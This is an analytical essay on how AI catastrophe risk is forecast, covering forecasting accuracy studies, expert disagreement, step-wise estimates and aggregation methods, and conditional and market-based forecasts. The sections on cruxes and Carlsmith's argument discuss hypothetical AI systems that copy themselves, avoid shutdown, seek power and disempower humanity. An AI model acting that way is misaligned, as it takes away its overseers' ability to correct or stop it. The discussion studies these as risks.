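The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) rounded 764,448 of its forecasts to increasingly coarse categories, such as the seven verbal grades that intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the fine distinctions had been informative. Friedman later told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities.

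This is good evidence against the idea that people cannot tell one small probability from another. But the small probabilities in this setting are ones like 5% and 2%. The 1,718 forecasters also answered only 288 questions. A thousand forecasts of the same election share one result, so the tournament supplied far fewer than the thousand rare events that F and G would need.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, with accurate forecasters tending to stay accurate. It is unknown whether that skill carries over to a very different kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her election record would not convince anyone. Hickman suggests relying on a more relevant record, by trusting people who have been right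 about the pace of AI. That is sensible, but in the XPT the participants with the best short-range records held no distinctive views on long-range risk.

The choice of score also matters more for rare events. Serafini and colleagues show that a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the real chance of extinction were 1%, someone who called it impossible would have a better expected score than someone who said 3%. The logarithmic score would rank them in the opposite order, because its penalty for a wrong 0% is infinite. Which score to use therefore depends partly on whether ruling out a real risk would do more harm than overestimating it.

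Looking back at past disasters and asking who predicted them is a poor way to measure forecasting skill. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that when people judge forecasts only by the extreme events that happened, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, and even the most skilful will look bad beside someone who predicts disaster every year.

Skill is even harder to measure when forecasts concern the size of a disaster. A forecast of how many people AI will kill is a probability distribution, and its far tail, which covers the highest death tolls, matters most. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts that differ only in their tails. A yes-or-no question with a fixed threshold, such as whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, avoids this problem, but measuring skill still requires many cases.

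### How accuracy falls with time

Little evidence exists on forecasts longer than a few years. Open Philanthropy found that historical long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the statistics needed to check them may no longer exist by the time they come due. The best evidence comes from a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked 47 people in all which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 asked in 1997 also forecast which borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score every answer.

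| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Errors grew with time in every row, but partly for a reason unrelated to skill. More countries change in 25 years than in five, so forecasters have more changes to miss. A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), allowed for this by measuring how often a country where the change happened had received a higher forecast than one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the others'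 from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no advantage.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the contrast to nuclear proliferation having more regular causes than border changes, an explanation Tetlock and colleagues find convincing. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Long-range forecasts can therefore still be reliable if forecasters understand the process. AI forecasters lack both the regular causes and the earlier examples that nuclear specialists learned from.

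The forecasters in the study also had an easier task than predicting extinction. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in the period. Answers had to be rounded to the nearest 10%, so a person who believed 4% and a person who believed one in a million both wrote 0. Nearly two-thirds of answers were 0. The study therefore did not measure skill at telling small probabilities apart.

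Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors and extended it. Just after 50 years, the extended curve shows the border forecasters doing no better than someone who always answers 50%. That date is speculative because the curve is based on only three time spans, but the XPT asked people to forecast 78 years ahead.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to extinction from AI because the event has no base rate to speak of. These were the average probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

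| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No nuclear war occurred by 2022, so the specialists scored better. Their score doesn't show whether they are better at forecasting the later dates, because the two groups almost agreed on those. It also depends on a single run of history. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years.

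### Checking consistency instead

Researchers can check whether a person's forecasts contradict one another before the outcome is known. For example, someone who sees an independent 1% chance of nuclear war each year should give 63% for the next hundred years, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. In the long-range study, people whose initial forecast was 10% or more usually raised it too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were the most accurate, also came closest to the correct arithmetic. Consistency might therefore be a sign of skill, but the overall difference in consistency between specialists and others was not statistically significant.

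Hickman's essay gives an example of such a check. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of arriving at one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The sceptic has to change at least one of the three, and would not have found the mistake if the estimate had been "negligible". But the check can't establish who is right, since a person who consistently believes 0.38% and another who consistently believes 3% would both pass.

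## Why informed forecasters disagree, and what combining their numbers does

Track records and consistency checks can't yet show whether a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% is nearer the truth than one who puts it at 0.1%, but researchers can study why the two disagree. The forecasters may know different facts, such as what the newest AI systems can do. They may agree on the facts but have different models of how AI develops, for example whether it would take years or centuries to go from matching people to dominating them. They may differ in general outlook, including how far they trust long chains of theoretical reasoning. Or they may have read the question differently, with one counting permanent loss of control as a catastrophe and the other counting only extinction. Sharing information can resolve disagreements about facts, and clearer wording can resolve misunderstandings.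 Differences in models and outlooks are harder to resolve, and they seem to account for most of the gap.

### The search for a decisive question

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the participants, who formed two groups of 11. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and others in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two groups show the extremes of informed opinion, not its usual spread.

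Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

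Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

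A better question is hard to find partly because a person's current estimate is already the average of the estimates she expects to hold after learning the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, her estimate must rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If a sceptic also gives the event a 20% chance, both expect her estimate to stay at 25% on average, however much the answer would move her. If the sceptic thinks the event is 60% likely, he expects her estimate to fall to 15.6% on average. As long as she remains the more worried of the two, a question can narrow the expected gap only if they disagree about what the answer will be. People who expect similar things by 2030 and very different things by 2100 will find few such questions.

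The two groups also differed in which evidence would inform them most. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or from AI visibly seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects. Both would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, probably because they would assume something important had happened.

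### What divided the two groups

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. Doubt that the technology will arrive does not explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

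The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

These models rested on more general outlooks. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

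The wording of the question mattered too. The two groups' medians had differed more than a hundredfold, but when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, they were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The institute changed both the deadline and the range of outcomes, so nobody can say how much each change narrowed the gap, but the sceptics clearly did not think that AI was safe in the long run.

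The original question was also narrower than "existential catastrophe" may suggest. It covered only extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but permanently under AI control would not count. One reader of the results, whose views were otherwise close to the concerned group's, thought extinction was about one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

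### Familiarity with the arguments

The collaboration's participants had all studied the case for AI risk, but many AI researchers have not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field used a survey to test whether this difference affects their opinions. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

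Of those who responded, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Another 21% knew it at least fairly well, which the paper's summary misreports as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only 15% of people familiar with this term agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

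Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the correlation of −0.23 can't establish this. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended. They knew the terms and worried far more than everyone else, so they alone could produce much of such a small correlation. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

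In the survey's one causal test, Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about the effect of months of study. Still, the collaboration had a similar result, with dozens of hours of reading and argument barely changing the sceptics' views.

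### Estimates built from steps

Dividing the path to catastrophe into steps can show where forecasters disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming every earlier claim was true. Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later asked its forecasters about the same six claims. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

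| Claim, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive versions that will | 40% | 58% |
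| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three claims. Their answers multiply to a 42% chance that people will have both the motive and the ability to build such AI and will find safe versions much harder to make, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They were much less worried about the remaining three claims, where their answers multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. A single overall probability would not have shown this pattern. The final claim is partly ethical, because it concerns how bad a world run by AI would be, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters about that.

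Small changes to the probability of each step have a large combined effect. Lowering each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%. Two people could agree to within 20 points on every step and still differ eightfold in their conclusions. Carlsmith found that his low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate from 5% to more than 10%.

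Many people find it difficult to estimate conditional steps. To judge the fifth claim, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. If she pictures today's world instead, her answer will probably be too low. She may also avoid very high probabilities because they feel overconfident. Someone who never goes above 90% can't reach more than 35% in a ten-step argument, even if every step is nearly certain. When asked directly for an overall estimate, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times what their six answers imply. Part of that difference may arise because a different person can supply the median for each step, but poor conditional reasoning would also produce it.

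Carlsmith tried to correct for this by restating his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again came to about 5%. As he acknowledges, this is a weak check because he already had the six-step answer in mind. He also defends the method in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointing out that someone who estimates the conclusion directly may not notice how many separate things have to happen.

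A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. AI might seek power without meeting Carlsmith's definition, or someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower limit for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. He excludes catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI.

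*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a deeper version of this objection, which is that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for humanity to become safe. The review compares this with a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The choice can greatly change the estimate. If a forecaster gives each of six steps a 60% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 4.7% if all six must happen for a catastrophe, but 95.3% if all six must happen for humanity to survive. A forecaster needs a reason, independent of the arithmetic, to think that one of these structures describes the world better.

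### Three ways to combine five forecasts

Faced with so much disagreement, people often combine the forecasts into one number. Suppose five forecasters give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. These are the results of three common methods:

| Method | Combined forecast | If the lowest answer were 0.001% | If the highest answer were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
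| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). Here it is about 0.042, which converts to a probability of 4.0%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead can produce a contradiction. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 99%, the geometric mean is about 10% for catastrophe and also about 10% for survival, but the two chances must add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% for each.

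The median is a sensible choice when some answers may be careless or insincere, because making an extreme answer more extreme doesn't change it. For the same reason, it discards information from anyone who has good grounds for an extreme answer.

The mean is right if one of the five forecasters has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. Its Brier score can also never be worse than the average of the individual scores. But high answers dominate the mean when most probabilities are small. In this example, the person who said 50% contributes 10 of the 15.2 percentage points.

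The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five are about equally skilled and looking at the same evidence, and each misjudges the odds by some random factor. Another advantage is that if everyone learns something that triples their odds, the combined odds also triple, which is not generally true of the mean. Its weakness is that answers near 0% or 100% can change the result a lot. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the combined forecast 0% whatever the others say, unless someone answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

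None of the three methods works well if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 5% and each discovers a different, independent fact that triples the odds. Each will report 13.6%, and all three methods will produce a combined forecast of 13.6%. Someone who knew both facts would say 32%. Combining forecasts is therefore a poor substitute for having people share their reasons.

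### Errors that forecasters share

Combining forecasts works best when mistakes are independent, because people who guess too high then offset those who guess too low. If the forecasters share a mistake, adding more of them won't remove it. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the average error of *N* people is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

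As *N* grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. If ρ were 0.3, averaging the forecasts of all 2,778 people in the 2023 AI Impacts survey would be no better than averaging three to four independent forecasts. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it is unlikely to be near zero, because forecasters read the same books, talk to the same colleagues and often choose their field for similar reasons.

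It can be hard to tell whether forecasts are independent. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. They may have reached their views separately, but if one persuaded the others, their answers deserve less weight than three independent ones.

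Other respondents considered the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group declined to give an estimate because they thought too little was known. No average can include this third group. Counting them as 0% would treat their uncertainty as confidence that AI is safe, and counting them as 50% would place them among the most alarmed people in the poll. Leaving them out is more honest, but the average then describes only experts who think the question can be answered.

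### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of forecasters. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, used answers from 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that artificial general intelligence had been invented. The essay's author then randomly picked one person's answer to each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The same survey can produce very different headline figures:

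| Way of combining the answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask people for the overall probability and combine their answers | 23.2% |
| Combine the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply random sets of answers, then take the mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply random sets of answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The author chose 1.6% as the headline estimate and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, as it was in about half of the simulations. One low answer makes a product small, and a high answer can't raise it again because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

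The method comes from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion civilisations or none besides our own, the expected number would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none, so the average is misleading. Critics of the essay replied that this reasoning doesn't carry over to a risk. If a coin toss decides whether the chance of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance before the toss is the mean, 18%. In the essay's simulation, about 5% of the worlds had a risk of at least 50%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

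The critics are right about this. If the simulations represent possible worlds, they imply a probability of 9.65%. That figure can be calculated without simulation, because the mean of products of independent draws is the product of the means. The geometric mean could still be a reasonable way to combine opinions, but then the simulations don't represent worlds, and there is no basis for saying that we probably live in a safe one. The survey answers don't show whether a respondent believes in two kinds of world. Someone who is sure that a fair coin will decide humanity's fate would answer 50%, and so would someone who can't tell whether humanity is almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, but only the second person believes in two kinds of world.

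Picking answers from different people also loses any connection between one person's answers. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to stop, and the author admits that the method fails when steps are related in this way. This made only a modest difference here. Multiplying each person's own six answers before taking the geometric mean gives about 2.3%. The author also acknowledges a more serious limitation, that the respondents may share a bias. If people in these communities exaggerate the danger, all four figures in the table are too high.

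The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave similar answers to everyone else on most steps. The exception was the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, which they put at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole sample. The superforecasters also differed from Carlsmith on this step; they gave it 5% and he gave it 40%.

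## Estimates that depend on choices not yet made

Two forecasters can agree about every technical question and still give very different estimates, because they expect people to make different choices. An unconditional estimate averages over those choices:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(choice) × P(catastrophe given that choice)

where the sum covers everything people might choose. Suppose there are only two possibilities, which are that companies and governments develop AI carefully or that they race. Three experts give these answers:

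| Expert | Chance of careful development | Risk if careful | Risk in a race | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 80% | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Carla | 20% | 2% | 30% | 24.4% |
| David | Any | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Ben and Carla agree about the technology, and Carla's estimate is three times Ben's only because she thinks careful development is less likely. An AI researcher may have special knowledge of the risks in the two middle columns, but estimating the chance of careful development is political forecasting, which a historian or a diplomat might do better.

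David gives the same estimate as Ben but would give the opposite advice. Ben and Carla both think that careful development would lower the risk by 28 percentage points, while David thinks it would not lower the risk at all. A government that asked all three for a single estimate and took the median would get 7.6%, and would learn nothing about whether to insist on careful development.

A change in someone's estimate is just as ambiguous. If Ben came to think that care was only 50% likely, his estimate would rise to 16% even though he had learned nothing new about AI. Similarly, some concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates because public and political attention to AI risk was growing.

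### The missing baseline

People who study natural risks can leave human responses out of their estimates, as astronomers do with asteroids. Including those responses would be dangerous. If engineers were sure to deflect any asteroid, the risk after counting deflection would be close to zero, and a government that cancelled the deflection programme for that reason would bring the original risk back.

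Climate change is harder to estimate because people cause it, but researchers still have a reasonable baseline. A factory owner gains almost nothing from the effect of her own emissions on the climate, so researchers can estimate what people would emit if they made no effort to protect the climate.

A forecaster can't estimate the risk from AI by assuming that people do nothing, because without human activity there would be no AI. It is also unrealistic to assume that people will keep making AI more capable but stop trying to make it safe. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so companies have to do some work on controlling it or they couldn't sell it.

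Companies do not have a strong commercial reason to prevent every danger, though. A company loses customers if its chatbot insults them, but it may have much less to gain from preventing a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. Forecasters can therefore disagree about which safety work is part of making a good product and which is an extra precaution. If they do not state their assumptions, one forecaster's "no special effort" may include work that another counts as a major effort.

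Estimates that depend on future choices can still be useful, but forecasters have to choose a baseline and describe it. They could assume, for example, that governments pass no new AI laws after a given date and that companies take only the precautions that pay for themselves. Any baseline is somewhat arbitrary, but forecasters who use the same one can compare their estimates.

### Low estimates that already count on regulation

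Suppose a forecaster agrees with Ben and Carla about the technology but is 99% sure that governments will force companies to be careful. Her overall estimate of the risk is about 2.3%, which is low because she expects regulation. An opponent of regulation could quote this estimate as proof that AI is safe enough without new rules. But if governments abandoned the rules for that reason and a race followed, the same forecaster would put the risk at 30%.

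Some LEAP forecasters who gave low estimates for mass death expected smaller AI disasters to prompt protective rules. Their estimates therefore can't show that such rules are unnecessary. A published median also doesn't show how much regulation each forecaster assumed.

High estimates have the same problem. Carla's 24.4% is high because she expects people to reject precautions that would work, which is a reason to regulate. Someone else might give the same estimate because he thinks no precaution would make any difference, and his reason wouldn't support regulation.

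### Observing a choice and making one

Forecasters can account for choices not yet made by giving conditional estimates, such as the risk of catastrophe with and without a pause in AI development. But even accurate conditional estimates can mislead a government about which option to choose.

Suppose that alignment, or getting AI to pursue the aims people intend, is equally likely to be hard or easy. Nobody knows which for certain, but governments see some of the evidence, so they are more likely to pause if it is hard. A pause halves the risk either way:

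| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 10% |
| Risk without a pause | 60% | 4% |
| Risk with a pause | 30% | 2% |

Most pauses happen when alignment is hard, so learning only that governments have paused raises the chance that it is hard from 50% to 89%. The risk of catastrophe is then 26.9%. Learning that they have not paused lowers the chance that alignment is hard to 18%, which makes the risk 14.2%. Catastrophe is almost twice as likely with a pause as without one, even though pausing always helps. In the same way, people who have just taken medicine are more likely to be ill than people who have not.

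Now suppose a government imposes a pause regardless of the evidence. This decision does not affect how hard alignment is, so the chance that alignment is hard stays at 50%. The risk is 16% with the pause and 32% without it.

The two kinds of conditional estimate differ only in how they weight the possible worlds, *w*:

P(catastrophe | pause) = Σ P(*w* | pause) × P(catastrophe | pause, *w*)

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = Σ P(*w*) × P(catastrophe | pause, *w*)

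Philosophers call the first kind of estimate evidential, because it treats the pause as evidence about the world, and the second causal. The notation "do" means that someone imposes the choice from outside. A government deciding whether to pause needs the causal estimate.

However, the formula for an unconditional estimate uses evidential estimates. Pauses happen 45% of the time in this example, so the overall risk is 0.45 × 26.9% + 0.55 × 14.2%, or 19.9%. Putting the causal estimates into the same formula gives 24.8%, which is too high because they don't account for governments' tendency to pause when a pause does the most good. An expert's conditional estimates can therefore add up correctly to her overall estimate and still be a poor guide to what to do. Ben's 2% and 30% are a good guide to the benefits of care only if the worlds where he expects people to be careful are otherwise as dangerous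 as the rest.

### Markets for conditional forecasts

Survey designers can ask the causal question directly, for instance by telling respondents to assume that a lottery decided whether to pause. Some economists and bloggers would prefer to get conditional forecasts from betting markets, where people lose money for being wrong. Economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government called "futarchy", which would use such markets to choose policies.

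In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson explains the idea with the example of a government deciding whether to move troops. Traders buy and sell one contract that pays $1 if the troops move and another that pays $1 if the troops move and war follows. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 10 cents, traders think there is a 25% chance of war if the troops move. A similar pair of contracts gives the traders' estimate of the chance of war if the troops stay, and the government can compare the two.

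Other markets refund traders if the condition is not met. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, conditional on Dynomight revealing their identity. A trader buys the contract for 12 cents. If Dynomight stays anonymous, the trader gets the 12 cents back. If Dynomight reveals their identity, the contract pays $1 if they have come out against aspartame and nothing if they have not.

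Dynomight objects that even a perfect market of this kind gives the evidential probability, meaning how likely an outcome is given that a choice is made, whether or not the choice causes it. An earlier essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes a case in which Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea. The market's probability of an attack is one in three if Clinton wins, but voters would be wrong to count that against her, because her winning doesn't affect the chance of an attack.

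Hanson accepts that the two kinds of estimate can differ and calls the problem *Decision Selection Bias*. He thinks it is manageable. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* proposes remedies that include letting insiders trade, announcing when the decision will be made, and using prices conditional on a random decision. The first two help traders learn what the decision-maker knows. In the example of the pause, suppose governments act on warning signs that appear 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Traders who have seen the same signs already put the chance that alignment is hard at 89%. They would put the risk at 26.9% with a pause and 53.8% without one, so their prices would correctly show that a pause halves the risk.

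This works only if traders know everything relevant that the government knows and still think the government could decide either way. That condition would be hard to meet for decisions about AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the best data on how much AI is speeding up AI research belong to the AI companies and are not public.

Random decisions solve the problem in principle, but the result depends on which decisions the market covers. Suppose the government tosses a coin in 5% of cases and follows its usual judgement in the rest. A market that covers every pause, however it was decided, would still put the risk at 26.3% with a pause and 15.0% without one, which is nearly as misleading as before. A market that covers only the pauses decided by coin would give the correct figures of 16% with a pause and 32% without one, but its traders would get their money back 95% of the time and so would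 have little reason to research carefully.

A government also seems very unlikely to let a coin flip decide whether to halt AI development. The markets would have to cover outcomes less severe than extinction, such as financial losses from AI accidents.

### Conditional forecasts of AI policy

Conditional forecasts about AI policy are scarce and imprecise. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came closest to making them. They put 18 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and five above it with pragmatic mitigations. Because they compared two courses of action for the same list of risks, the difference plausibly reflects the effect they expected the mitigations to have.

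The two counts are still weak evidence of how much the mitigations would help. A risk that dropped below 10% could have fallen from 11% to 9% or from 60% to 1%. The experts also judged the measures as a package, so a government can't tell from the counts which ones to adopt.

LEAP's forecasts are more precise, but they are conditional on slow or rapid AI progress rather than on a policy. The experts' median for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. That difference of eight percentage points may overstate how much risk a policy of slowing AI down would remove. Progress might be slow because current methods stop working well, in which case AI might be less dangerous anyway. A law that slowed down companies whose methods still worked would not have that advantage.

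A law could still give society more time to adapt, so it would probably bring some of the same benefit. The effect of a deliberate slowdown could even be larger than eight points if governments usually slow AI down when it is already unusually dangerous, as in the pause example.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a conditional forecast, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but they don't give a number. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how their projections would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. For the answers to be useful for policy, the questions would have to specify the measure and when it takes effect, and respondents would have to assume that governments adopted it for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Asking separately how likely governments are to adopt the measure would then show how much of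 each person's overall estimate is a political forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can itself affect what people choose. Suppose that AI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if nobody published an estimate, and that the more alarming the published estimate is, the more precautions people take. If *p* is the published estimate, let the risk be

*R*(*p*) = 30% − 0.8*p*

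Publishing a forecast can change the risk it estimates. In a simple example, the risk is 30% if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to take precautions that lower the risk by 0.8 points. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the risk falls to 6%. If she then publishes 6%, people relax and the risk rises to 25.2%. The only estimate that matches the resulting risk is 16.7%, the solution to *p* = 30% − 0.8*p*.

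*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. A traffic service has the same problem when it announces that a road is clear and drivers then fill it.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani gave a more hopeful answer. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that might lead voters to back the expected winner or the underdog. All three showed that a correct public prediction exists as long as a tiny change in the prediction never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

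A square graph shows why, with the published estimate along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0% to 100%. The estimate equals the risk on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal somewhere.

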